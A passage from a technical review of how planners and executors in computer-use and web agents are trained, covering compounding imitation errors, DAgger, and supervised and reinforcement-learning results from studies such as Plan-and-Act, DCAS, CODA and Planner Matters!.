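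General-purpose models also write usable plans for websites they have never trained on, so planning skill can transfer if a model learns it from broad enough data. These experiments show that fine-tuning on a narrow set of problems doesn't produce planning skill that transfers. This matters for computer use because users keep asking for new things in new programs.

### Mistakes that change the next screen

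The remaining premise concerns errors that feed on themselves. Suppose a model imitates an expert over a task of T steps. On the screens that the expert visits, it makes a mistake with probability ε. If mistakes had no effect on later screens, it would make Tε of them on average. But a wrong action can lead to a page that appears in no demonstration. The model hasn't learned what to do there, so in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step t then spoils T − t + 1 steps, and the expected number of mistakes is at most

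$$\varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

This grows with the square of the task's length. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general version of the result. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

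where J is the total cost of a task, π is the imitator, π* is the expert and each step costs between 0 and 1. The general bound is looser than the sum above because it allows the error rate to differ between steps.

With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, independent mistakes would average 0.2 per task, while the sum gives 2.1 and the general bound gives 4. Ross and colleagues cite an example from sequence prediction that comes close to the sum, with 1.86 mistakes at the same error rate and length. Its formula fits a process in which one wrong output makes all the later ones wrong until a second error happens to reverse it.

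A grounder that learns from separate screenshots has T = 1, so the bound is ε. Nearly the same is true of a planner that writes its whole plan before the first action, because nothing it did could have affected the opening page. But a planner that revises after every action has as many steps as the executor.

The bound therefore differs between models that act once and models that act repeatedly, and some planners act only once. In Aghzal and colleagues' web tasks, the human plans had about three subgoals and the agent took about seven actions. If a planner made one decision per subgoal and had the same error rate as an executor that chose its own actions, the executor's worst case would be more than five times as bad (49ε compared with 9ε). For such an executor, this premise suggests that planning is easier to imitate.

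How close an agent comes to the worst case depends on whether it can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues show that if a single wrong action adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over immediately, the total extra cost is at most uTε. For example, u is small for opening the wrong menu, which one key press closes, and large for sending an email to the wrong person.

This result requires ε to be the error rate on the screens the model itself reaches, which ordinary demonstrations don't cover. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, collects the missing examples. The model attempts the task, the expert labels each screen the model reached with the right action, and the model trains on the old and new examples together.

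Theorists have since questioned how much the quadratic bound matters. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied plain imitation with the logarithmic loss, which supervised fine-tuning also uses. They assume that the model uses the same parameters at every step, that it is able to represent the expert's behaviour, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. The imitator's shortfall is then at most of the order of

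$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies the model could learn. The length of the task doesn't appear. If the only reward is one point for success, R is 1, and a longer task needs more demonstrations only if it also calls for a more complicated policy. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly.

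In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall stayed level or shrank slightly as the tasks got longer.

This undermines the conclusion that longer tasks must need quadratically more demonstrations, although the earlier bound still holds for a given error rate per step. The number of demonstrations needed can still grow quadratically if the expert's choices vary and rewards add up over the steps. People presumably vary more when writing plans than when clicking a named button, so having many acceptable plans could matter here too. Quadratic growth is less of a risk for computer tasks with a single reward at the end.

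Language-model agents drift away from the experts they imitate in practice. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues measured this drift in agents that fix software bugs (*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, 2025). They converted the history of each attempt into a list of numbers at every turn, then compared the imitators' histories with the expert's. The distance between them fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, then rose more slowly.

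Lauffer and colleagues then let the student model start each task and had the expert take over at a random turn. They trained the student only on the expert's part of the successful attempts. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 3,000 ordinary demonstrations solved 36.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. One trained on 2,000 ordinary demonstrations and 961 of the mixed attempts solved 40.0%.

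Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, used a method closer to the original algorithm, in which the student and teacher take turns at random and the teacher labels every situation. On almost the same set of repairs, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded 27.3% of the time, compared with 22.9% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. An 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 29.8% of the time, compared with 23.4%.

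They also checked how closely the smaller model matched its teacher in situations that its own actions had led to. The match improved and then worsened during training on ordinary demonstrations, but stayed close with the mixed attempts.

These agents type commands and edit code, and one model makes all the decisions. The results therefore support the claim that repeated choices are harder to imitate, but don't show whether the difficulty is in the subgoals or the individual actions.

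Grounding errors also compound over the course of a task, even if the grounder learned from single screenshots. A grounder that is right 95% of the time completes 20 clicks without a miss only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% accuracy, it does so 82% of the time. A planner that makes three decisions, each 95% reliable, gets all of them right 86% of the time. So a grounder may need a much lower error rate than a planner for the agent to be useful.

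Retries help a great deal. If the agent detected every miss and retried once, with the same 95% chance of success, it would complete all 20 clicks 95% of the time. But the grounder isn't designed to detect misses, and agents often repeat an action that has had no effect.

### Reasons to expect the opposite

Planning may be easier to train than grounding partly because language models' training text already contains so many examples of it. Manuals, help pages and forum answers tell people to open the settings, choose "Language" and restart the program, which is roughly a list of subgoals. They almost never give a button's pixel coordinates. GPT-4o could write sensible plans even though it found almost none of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro.

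Li, Chen and Varakantham make a similar distinction within planning. They think models do well at household tasks and Minecraft because the internet has plenty of text about them, and do badly at formal planning because there is little text about it. Most computer tasks are probably closer to household tasks in this respect.

A planner's head start from pretraining may reduce the extra training it needs, but it may also leave fewer easy gains, so planning isn't necessarily easier to fine-tune. Llama-3-8B went from 0% to 91.3% on four-block problems after 1,000 examples, a gain that was possible partly because it started at zero. Fine-tuning could improve clicking a lot for the same reason. The knowledge a planner still lacks after pretraining is likely to be the kind people seldom write down, such as how one company's expense system works, and examples of that are hard to get.

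Plans can also vary more than clicks and still work. A click misses the 40-by-20-pixel button if it lands more than 20 pixels to the left or right of the centre, or more than 10 pixels above or below it. A planner can write "open the contributors page" or "find the list of contributors" and get the same result, and a good executor will skip an unnecessary step. A roughly right plan is therefore far more useful than a roughly right click, provided the executor doesn't follow the plan too literally.

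Su's broader argument starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers can match adults at intelligence tests or draughts fairly easily but struggle to match the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The usual explanation is that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while symbolic thought is at most about two million years old, so the skills that feel effortless to people may be the most intricate. Su sees the same pattern in 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad while computer-use agents scored roughly 30–60% on benchmarks of mostly simple tasks.

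If the paradox applied inside an agent, finding a button would be harder for a model than planning. That looked right in 2024, but it fits the evidence less well now that the strongest models find most of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro.

Su doesn't make that prediction himself. He compares mathematics and coding with computer use as a whole, and he lists hierarchical planning, perception and memory among the things that make computer use hard. Several of his examples are about knowing how software works. The same piece of work is called an "issue" in GitHub, a "ticket" in Jira and a "card" in Trello. Amazon's cloud console has hundreds of services that combine into thousands of workflows, and professionals typically need months of training to earn a certificate in it. An agent could click accurately in that console and still choose the wrong service.

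## Supervised fine-tuning of the planner and of the executor

The most direct way to compare the planner and the executor is to fine-tune each one separately and measure how much the whole agent improves. Erdogan and colleagues come closest to doing this for web agents. Their system, Plan-and-Act, uses two copies of the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one as planner and one as executor. The planner writes high-level steps, and the executor chooses each action and the page element it applies to. Both models read pages as code, so neither has to locate anything in an image.

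### Plans worked out backwards from clicks

Recordings of successful attempts contain actions but no plans for a planner to learn from. Erdogan and colleagues found that when a strong model wrote plans from the request alone, they often didn't match how the websites worked, since the model had never seen the sites. They therefore started from successful attempts and worked backwards to the plans.

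The WebArena-Lite benchmark comes with 1,113 training examples. These appear to be whole trajectories, because each one also yields a plan. GPT-4o read five training requests at a time and wrote ten similar ones. WebRL-Llama-3.1-70B, a web agent that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, then tried to carry out the new requests, and a smaller model judged which attempts had succeeded. This produced another 923 trajectories.

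For each successful attempt, GPT-4o received the request, the opening page and a numbered list of the actions. It grouped the actions into as few high-level steps as it could and assigned each action to a step, in the original order. Each plan therefore matched a sequence of actions that had worked. GPT-4o also had to leave out details of the interface, such as scrolling down to find a button.

A request to create a shipping report for certain dates, in the administration pages of an online shop, shows how steps and actions line up:

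| Step in the plan | Actions |
|---|---|
| Open the shipping report in the "Reports" section | Click "Reports", click "Shipping" |
| Enter the date range | Type the start date, type the end date |
| Generate the report | Click "Show Report" |
| Make sure the whole report is visible | Scroll down |
| Tell the user that the report is ready | Exit with a message |

This attempt would give the executor seven training examples and the planner one, close to the average ratio of eight to one.

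Working backwards is risky because GPT-4o has information about how the attempt turned out. The risk was greatest when it wrote examples of plans revised mid-task, because it could mention a search result that wouldn't yet be available to the real planner. The instructions forbade this, so a plan could tell the executor to look through the search results for gas stations but couldn't name one before the results appeared.

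Because plans were scarce, Erdogan and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate 10,000 more requests with plans but no actions. They gave it samples of the existing pairs and restricted it to what those samples showed to be possible on each website. They then tested the planner on held-out tasks and sorted its failures into types. For each type, a language model picked out training examples that might help, and GPT-4o wrote variations on them, which added 5,000 plans.

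Many of these failures came from missing knowledge of a particular program. When the user wanted a product marked as out of stock, the planner tried to disable the product instead of changing its stock attribute. To set a status message on GitLab, it looked for an "Edit status" button that doesn't exist. Some of the mistakes are close to errors in choosing the next action, so the extra plans probably taught the planner some of that middle decision too.

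GPT-4o wrote 15,000 plans in under an hour. Erdogan and colleagues estimate that collecting as many trajectories would have taken days or weeks, because an agent has to carry out every action on a real page. No agent carried out the plans, however, so some may not work. In *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, Si, Zhao and colleagues also train a planner on plans from a stronger model, but they filter the plans first.

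### What each round of training added

Erdogan and colleagues combined planners at different stages of training with three executors. One executor had no fine-tuning, one learned from the 1,113 original trajectories, and one learned from those and the 923 new ones, which makes 2,036. These are the success rates on the 165 test tasks, with each row adding to the training of the row above:

| Planner | Untrained executor | Executor tuned on 1,113 trajectories | Executor tuned on 2,036 trajectories |
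|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85% | 36.36% | 36.97% |
| Untrained | 14.21% | 17.16% | 23.63% |
| Tuned on 1,113 plans | 22.42% | 16.36% | 20.60% |
| 923 more plans, from the new trajectories | 24.24% | 27.28% | 30.30% |
| 10,000 synthetic plans | 27.10% | 38.18% | 39.40% |
| 5,000 plans aimed at its failures | 29.63% | 42.42% | 43.63% |
| Revises the plan after every action | 44.24% | 48.48% | 53.94% |
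| Both parts reason before answering | – | – | 57.58% |

Without a planner, the 0.61 percentage points gained from the extra 923 trajectories amount to a single task.

With an untrained planner, the trained executor's success rate was 17.16%, less than half the 36.36% of the trained agent with no planner. The two trained models aren't quite the same, because the agents in the top row learned to act without plans and the other trained executors learned to follow them. Erdogan and colleagues think the planner wrote poor plans because it lacked knowledge of these websites, and that those plans confused the executor. Peng and colleagues saw something similar when they told a small untrained model to write subgoals before acting. Its success rate on text-based household tasks fell from 8.3% to 2.9%, although planning generally helped after reinforcement learning.

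Fine-tuning the planner on 1,113 plans didn't help the trained executor either. Erdogan and colleagues blame overfitting, meaning the planner had learned its training plans too closely to write good ones for new tasks. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same planner raised the *untrained* executor's success rate from 14.21% to 22.42%. Its plans must have improved, at least for an executor that hadn't learned to rely on them.

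The trained executor may have relied too heavily on its plans. Its training plans came from the same actions it was learning to reproduce, so following the plan was always right. A real planner makes mistakes, and this training would not have taught the executor to work around them. The iPhone agent PGGA-2B seemed to have the same weakness. A possible remedy, which Erdogan and colleagues don't try, is to train the executor on the planner's own plans, mistakes included, much as DAgger trains a model on the situations its own actions lead to.

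Adding the 10,000 synthetic plans raised the success rate of the executor tuned on 1,113 trajectories by 10.9 percentage points, but that of the untrained executor by only 2.9. With these plans, the tuned executor finally did better than the agent without a planner, though only by three tasks. Good plans seem to help more when the executor can follow them well.

The 5,000 plans aimed at known failures added another 4.2 points with the executor tuned on 1,113 trajectories, or about 0.85 points per thousand plans, compared with 1.09 for the previous 10,000. Erdogan and colleagues present this as evidence for targeting the planner's weaknesses, but they don't compare it with adding 5,000 more ordinary plans, so their results don't show whether the targeting itself helped.

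When the plan is revised after every action, the planner largely chooses the next action. Revising the plan this way helped the executor without fine-tuning most, by 14.6 points, compared with 6.1 and 10.3 points for the fine-tuned executors. The executor without fine-tuning then reached 44.24%, slightly more than any combination with a fixed plan.

The system in the last row adds written reasoning to both the planner and the executor, with examples from another open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. It solved six more tasks, but it's unclear how much each part contributed. When Erdogan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data, it reached 53.33%, one task short of the 70-billion-parameter system without reasoning. So on this benchmark, good training data could largely make up for a much smaller model size.

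### Tuning one part, then both

Four of these scores make a two-by-two comparison. With neither part tuned, the agent completed 14.21% of tasks. Tuning only the executor, on 1,113 trajectories, raised this to 17.16%, and tuning only the planner, on all of its data for fixed plans, raised it to 29.63%. Tuning both gave 42.42%. The joint gain is larger than the two separate gains put together:

$$(42.42-14.21)-\big[(17.16-14.21)+(29.63-14.21)\big]=28.21-18.37=9.84$$

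When a task requires both parts to work, tuning both should bring some extra gain. Tuning the executor multiplied the success rate by 1.21, and tuning the planner multiplied it by 2.09. If these effects multiplied, the agent with both parts tuned would complete about 35.8% of tasks. It completed more, which suggests that training each part made training the other more useful.

But 165 tasks are too few to be confident in this result. The standard error of a success rate $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/165}$, or about 3.8 percentage points for the 42.42%. The 9.84-point figure depends on four such scores, and its standard error would be about 6.6 points if their errors were independent. The true standard error is probably smaller, because all four agents attempted the same tasks, but chance could still account for the result. Three of the four scores also don't correspond to a whole number of tasks out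 of 165, so Erdogan and colleagues may have calculated them differently from the rest.

The comparison is also unequal, because the planner had learned from about 17,000 plans. The executor's 1,113 trajectories contain roughly 8,900 actions, if they were as long as the new ones, and it had no examples aimed at its own failures. Fortunately, the full set of results allows fairer comparisons, in which both parts learn from the same trajectories:

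| Training data | Neither tuned | Executor only | Planner only | Both | Joint gain minus separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 1,113 trajectories for both | 14.21% | 17.16% | 22.42% | 16.36% | −9.01 |
| The same 2,036 trajectories for both | 14.21% | 23.63% | 24.24% | 30.30% | −3.36 |
| 1,113 trajectories for the executor, all plans for the planner | 14.21% | 17.16% | 29.63% | 42.42% | +9.84 |
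| 2,036 trajectories for the executor, all plans for the planner | 14.21% | 23.63% | 29.63% | 43.63% | +4.58 |

With the same 2,036 trajectories, tuning the executor added 9.42 percentage points and tuning the planner added 10.03, a difference of one task. Measured by trajectories, then, neither part was clearly harder to fine-tune. Measured by training examples, the planner was much easier, because it gained as much from 2,036 plans as the executor did from about 16,300 actions. (A plan is a good deal longer than an action, so each one also teaches more.)

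Tuning both the planner and the executor gives no extra benefit in the equal comparisons. With 1,113 trajectories, the agent did worse with both parts tuned than with only the planner tuned. The two kinds of training reinforced each other only after the planner was trained on thousands of additional plans, which fits the idea that a trained executor needs reliable plans.

The trained agent without a planner had to learn to plan as well as execute, but it is a strong competitor. The best agent with a fixed plan and the same 1,113 trajectories solved only ten more tasks, even though it also had a second 70-billion-parameter model and nearly 16,000 additional plans.

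The planner's gains also depend on the sources of its training data. GPT-4o wrote the plans, so fine-tuning partly copied a stronger model's knowledge into a weaker one. However, GPT-4o completes only 13.9% of these tasks when it acts as the agent, compared with 49.1% for the WebRL model. Much of the useful knowledge about the websites presumably came from the successful trajectories that GPT-4o was given. A team without a capable agent to produce such trajectories, or people to record their own work, would have less to train on.

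### An earlier attempt with separate modules

In *Agent Lumos*, Yin, Brahman and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned separate modules, each built on the open model Llama-2-7B. The planning module writes subgoals in ordinary words. The module they call "grounding" turns a subgoal into one or more actions, so it makes the middle decision and is closer to an executor. On web pages, a separate ranking model locates the element, so neither module learns to do that.

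They also created their training data by working backwards from existing solutions. GPT-4 rewrote solutions to mathematics problems, questions about texts and pictures, and recorded web tasks as subgoals with matching actions. This gave 55,382 examples for planning and 55,499 for grounding. The numbers are nearly equal because each example is a whole conversation, with a turn for each subgoal, whereas Erdogan and colleagues count every action separately. Only 1,007 conversations for each module came from web tasks.

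On Mind2Web, the two modules got 27.6% of steps right, compared with 25.3% for one model trained on the same data to do both jobs. On six tests outside the web, the two modules led by 0.4 to 6.3 percentage points when the planning module waited for each result before writing its next subgoal. When it wrote all its subgoals at once, they did better on both mathematics tests but worse on the other four. Two modules have twice as many parameters as one, so even the consistent advantage isn't necessarily due to dividing the work.

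Yin and colleagues didn't test the agent with only one module trained, so their results don't show which module's training mattered more. They did test how to divide the work between the modules. When every subgoal corresponded to exactly one action, which left the grounding module little to decide, accuracy fell from 45.9% to 44.3% on HotpotQA and from 65.7% to 63.3% on StrategyQA, another set of multi-step reasoning questions.

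### Planning turns and execution turns from the same attempts

A more recent experiment controls the data better, but for agents that repair software by typing commands. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, ran the open model GLM-4.7 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. The model planned each repair and then carried it out. The researchers kept 576 attempts that had fixed the bug and used them to fine-tune a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. One version learned only from the planning phase, which gave 14,162 examples. The other learned from both phases, with 36,259 examples. They tested each version with and without a plan of its own on the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified:

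| Fine-tuning | Acts straight away | Writes a plan first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 48.2% |
| Planning phase only | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Planning and execution phases | 52.8% | 55.8% |

The planning phase alone raised the score by 11 points when the model acted straight away. Adding about 22,000 execution examples made no clear difference in that setting, but raised the score by 2.6 points when the model wrote a plan first. With 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the 2.6-point gain could be chance. Thangarajah and colleagues take the gain as a sign that a model needs to see plans carried out before it can use them well.

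The comparison lacks a version trained only on execution. Such a version might have gained just as much, in which case either half of the data would be enough.

In this study, "planning" also includes exploring the code. The model can spend up to 500 turns exploring before it writes its plan, and the planning phase supplied about 25 training examples per attempt. Most of these must be decisions about which file to open or what to search for next. Thangarajah and colleagues call such habits implicit planning and argue that the model learned how Claude Code organises work. Aghzal and colleagues would probably call many of the same decisions execution. The model may also have learned the more ordinary skill of using Claude Code's tools.

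The tests in other coding programs fit both explanations. When the model wrote a plan first, fine-tuning on both phases raised its success rate by 7.6 points in Claude Code, 2.0 in OpenCode and 5.2 in mini-swe-agent, a very simple program that only accepts typed commands. Some of what the model learned carried over, but much of it evidently didn't.

Thangarajah and colleagues also gave the untrained model plans written by stronger models. Plans by Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its success rate to 57.8%, two points above the fine-tuned model using its own plans. Plans by Claude Opus 4.5, the more capable model overall, gave success rates of only 54.2% to 56.0%. The difference is small, but it may be because Opus's plans required more skill than the smaller model had. If so, the strongest planner may not write the best training plans for a weak executor.

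### How much a subgoal label is worth

Subgoal labels may help most when there are few demonstrations. *Learning to Act with Task Progress* (2026) describes training a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 98, 200, 404 or 808 successful attempts at ALFWorld's household tasks. One version learned to output only the next action. Another also learned to name the current stage of the task, which is roughly its subgoal. The stage labels helped most clearly with 200 demonstrations, but with 404 or 808 the action-only version had caught up on average. Subgoal labels may therefore reduce the number of demonstrations a model needs without raising its eventual success rate. But the version with stage labels also selected its actions differently, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

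*From Coarse to Fine* (2026) trains the planner and uses Llama-3.1-8B to carry out the plans. The planner first learns by supervised fine-tuning and then from pairs of better and worse plans. On ALFWorld household tasks similar to the training tasks, the agent succeeded 54.3% of the time after both stages, 48.8% without the comparisons between plans, and only 25.5% without supervised fine-tuning. On ScienceWorld's simulated science tasks, the scores were closer together, at 58.8%, 51.0% and 48.3% respectively. Supervised fine-tuning made the larger difference on ALFWorld, where a planner apparently can't learn much from comparisons until it can write a reasonable plan.

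Unlike these two experiments, *Video2GUI* (2026) involves a screen, but it trains a single model on trajectories and grounding examples together. Leaving out the trajectories reduced success on AndroidWorld's phone tasks from 31.9% to 24.1% but hardly affected the ScreenSpot-Pro score. Leaving out the grounding examples cut that score from 56.9% to 49.8%. So neither kind of data could replace the other. The trajectories teach next-action choice more than the writing of subgoals, and the two drops can't be compared because they are on different tests.

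For agents that work from screenshots, *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the full comparison of training the planner alone, the executor alone and both. The training used reinforcement learning instead of recorded examples.

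## Reinforcement learning on one part with the other frozen

Supervised fine-tuning needs a correct plan to copy, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a score for what the agent did. This suits planners, because an agent can try out a plan and be scored on the result even when no program could check the plan itself. Several groups freeze the executor's parameters while the planner learns. Any change in the score then comes from the plans or from luck, not from a change in how the executor follows them.

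In most of the studies below, the planner writes subgoals and also gives the executor an instruction at every step, so training the planner also trains most of the middle decision, the choice of the next action.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

GRPO, which trained some of the grounders described earlier, also works for whole tasks. The model attempts the same task several times, and the advantage of each attempt is again how far its score is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations.

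*Planner Matters!* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an attempt 5 points for full success, 3 for partial success and 1 for failure. Suppose four attempts score 5, 3, 1 and 1. The average is 2.5 and the standard deviation about 1.66, so the advantages are +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. Training makes the text that the model wrote in the first two attempts more likely and the text in the other two less likely. If the scores had been 5, 5, 5 and 3, the partial success would have had an advantage of −1.73, because the model's other attempts at that task scored higher.

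The size of each change has a limit. Let $A_i$ be the advantage of attempt $i$, and let $\rho_i$ be the probability of the model's output under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that made the attempt. GRPO maximises the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

where clip keeps $\rho_i$ within the stated range. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, the model gains nothing from making a good output more than 20% likelier in one round. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, usually the model before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, left the penalty out because it slowed training without improving the results.

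A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score, so Wu and colleagues kept only the 320 training tasks that their model had solved at least once in six tries.

### One score for many decisions

An agent may write ten plan steps before it gets a single score. Suppose it has to find a product between $50 and $100 on Amazon. It searches, applies the price filter, opens an unsuitable product, goes back and opens a suitable one. The attempt succeeds, but the score doesn't show that the filter helped and that opening the unsuitable product wasted time. Working out which decisions contributed to the result is called credit assignment.

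The simplest way to assign credit is to give every decision the same amount. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this in AgentFlow, a system that answers questions with tools such as web search and a Python interpreter. At each turn, the planner chooses a subgoal and a tool, and the executor runs the tool. If the final answer is right, every planner turn in that attempt gets the same positive advantage, including the useless ones. Wu and colleagues do the same with their web planner and acknowledge that it makes credit assignment coarse.

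Training on one score for the whole attempt can still work, because useful steps appear more often in successful attempts, but it takes many attempts. If a step raised the chance of success from 30% to 50%, the difference would reach two standard errors only after about 46 attempts with the step and 46 without it. Li and colleagues prove that their method is equivalent to a series of separate single-turn updates, which simplifies the training, but the turns still share one noisy score.

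The frozen executor also adds noise to the planner's reward. If it carries out a perfect plan only 60% of the time, perfect plans will be scored as failures 40% of the time.

### Scoring a plan by the action it leads to

Some researchers score each plan step separately, using the action that the executor takes in response. *CODA* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) pairs a 32-billion-parameter planner, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with a frozen 7-billion-parameter executor, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. At each step the planner writes its immediate objective and chooses the element to use. The executor turns this into a command, such as a click at certain coordinates. Sun and colleagues trained only the planner because they had found that the executor usually followed a well-structured plan accurately.

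During training, the planner writes several candidate plans for the same screen, and the executor produces an action $a$ for each. If $a^*$ is the action labelled as correct, the reward is

$$r=\mathbb{1}\big[\text{type}(a)=\text{type}(a^*)\big]+r_{\text{dist}}(a,a^*)$$

The first term of the reward is 1 if the action is of the right type, such as a click, and 0 otherwise. The second runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how close the action's details, such as its coordinates, are to the right ones. GRPO compares the rewards and adjusts only the planner's text.

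The planner gets a score for every step this way, but a near miss on the screen can be a serious mistake in the plan. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a model working alone tries to set the date in Celestia, an astronomy program, and clicks the "Navigation" menu instead of "Time", which is about 25 pixels away. If the distance term took off only 0.05 for that error, a plan to open "Navigation" would earn 1.95 out of 2. In a group of four with one correct plan, two "Navigation" plans and one that earns nothing, the advantages would be +0.62 for the correct plan, +0.56 for each "Navigation" plan and −1.73 for the last, so training would encourage the wrong menu almost as much as the right one.

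The labels come from another model, which classifies complete attempts as successes or failures. If it classifies an attempt as successful and free of errors and wasted steps, every action in the attempt is labelled correct. A single query to the base model was too lenient, with a precision of 41.5% on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of tasks in scientific software. Sun and colleagues raised this to 69.5% by fine-tuning the judge, combining it with the original model, showing the screenshots at different resolutions and requiring four votes to agree. About three in ten of the attempts the judge accepts are still failures, and it misses about a quarter of the real successes (its recall is 74.2%). The share of wrong labels is probably smaller than three in ten, since a failed attempt can contain many sensible actions.

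Training one planner on all four ScienceBoard programs at once worked poorly, so Sun and colleagues trained a specialist for each. They then had the specialists attempt more tasks, kept about 770 trajectories that the judge accepted, and used them for supervised fine-tuning of a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-VL-32B. These are success rates averaged over eight attempts:

| Agent | Algebra | Biochemistry | Maps and geography | Astronomy | Average |
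|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B alone | 10.48% | 13.79% | 1.47% | 4.55% | 7.57% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | 6.49% | 10.24% | 0.80% | 3.03% | 5.14% |
| Four specialist planners with the executor | 13.71% | 26.29% | 7.72% | 9.85% | 14.39% |
| One planner fine-tuned on their trajectories | 20.16% | 32.23% | 14.71% | 17.05% | 21.04% |

The results don't include a score for the two models working together before any training, so the rise from 7.57% to 14.39% combines the effect of training with that of adding a better executor.

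The increase from 14.39% to 21.04% is easier to interpret, because the planner started from the same base model and worked with the same executor. Supervised fine-tuning improved this planner a lot once it had good trajectories to copy. The student could beat its teachers partly because it trained only on their successful attempts, which show better planning than they usually manage. The specialists solved 32.12% of the test tasks at least once in eight attempts, more than twice their average success rate. The student also learned from all four programs.

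*Training High-Level Schedulers with Execution-Feedback Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon GUI Automation* (Deng, Ju and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar reward for phone tasks. Its Coordinator writes one instruction per step, and a frozen executor, GUI-R1-7B, finds the element and acts. A third model, the State Tracker, keeps a written summary of progress, because a phone's home screen looks the same at the start of a task and halfway through. The details of the action, such as where the click lands, account for 72% of the reward, the action type for 18% and the output format for 10%.

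The Coordinator trains first, with correct summaries from the dataset. Then it is frozen too, and the State Tracker learns to write summaries that lead the other two models to the right action. Before this, both models have a short round of supervised fine-tuning. The scores below are shares of recorded steps that the agent got right, not shares of finished tasks:

| Coordinator and State Tracker | AMEX | GUI-Odyssey |
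|---|---|---|
| None (executor alone) | 43.69% | 38.79% |
| GPT-5 with prompts | 35.80% | 42.47% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 36.54% | 42.89% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.48% | 53.69% |

On AMEX, adding high-level models made the executor worse until those models were trained with reinforcement learning. Plan-and-Act also found that adding an untrained planner hurt performance. But the supervised stage in the AMEX work was a single pass through the data, meant only to teach the models their roles, so the AMEX results don't show how much supervised fine-tuning could have improved them.

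The tests also favour the trained models over GPT-5. They count only the recorded action as correct, though *GUI-Libra* (2026) points out that other actions may also work. Training on recorded steps teaches a planner which valid routes the annotators tended to take, and GPT-5 had no such training.

The trained planner also helped executors it hadn't trained with. On GUI-Odyssey it raised the score of GUI-Owl-7B from 35.82% to 46.65%, and that of the larger GUI-Owl-32B from 39.60% to 56.75%. The larger model did nearly as well (53.88%) when it filled all three roles itself with no extra training, and on AMEX it did better that way (56.34%) than with the trained planner (52.05%). A small trained planner therefore seems most useful to an executor that can't plan well itself.

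### Training the planner, the actor or both

In *Planner Matters!*, Wu and colleagues trained each part in turn, which none of the work above does. At each step, the planner updates a short plan and outputs the single next step. The executor, which they call the actor, receives the task, the plan and a numbered list of elements, and outputs an action. In an Amazon example on the project page, the planner outputs "Select the price range $50 - $100" and the actor clicks element 45. The planner has made nearly all of the middle decision, and the actor doesn't have to locate a pixel. A third module supplies memories of past successes.

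The planner is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the actor and memory module in the main system are smaller, with 3 billion parameters each. In one version only the planner learned, in another only the actor, and in a third both did, as a single model with shared parameters. The percentages fit 41 tasks each for Amazon and Google Maps, 42 for Coursera and 45 for Allrecipes, which gives these totals:

| Part trained | Amazon | Google Maps | Coursera | Allrecipes | All 169 tasks |
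|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 68.3% | 58.5% | 38.1% | 28.9% | 81 (47.9%) |
| Actor | 48.8% | 58.5% | 31.0% | 22.2% | 67 (39.6%) |
| Both, with shared parameters | 48.8% | 58.5% | 42.9% | 13.3% | 68 (40.2%) |

Training the planner gave the best total, but the evidence is weaker than the Amazon results alone suggest. Its lead over actor training is 14 tasks, or 8.3 points. Eight of those tasks are on Amazon, and all three versions tied on Google Maps. If the results were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 5.4 points. A gap at least this large in either direction would then occur about one time in eight even if the two kinds of training worked equally well.

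Using the same tasks for every version probably makes the true error somewhat smaller. But each row appears to come from one training run, and another run could have given a different result. Vattikonda and colleagues, who compared 1,370 training configurations for web agents, warn that results from a single random seed are "noisy and misleading".

It is harder to say how much each kind of training added, because Wu and colleagues report two scores for the system before training, 68 and 75 of these tasks solved. Against 68, training the planner added 13 tasks, and the other two versions hardly changed the total. Against 75, training the planner added six, and the other two versions solved seven or eight fewer. Neither baseline is perfect, because the training comparison seems to have left out one kind of memory. With either one, there is no sign that training the actor helped.

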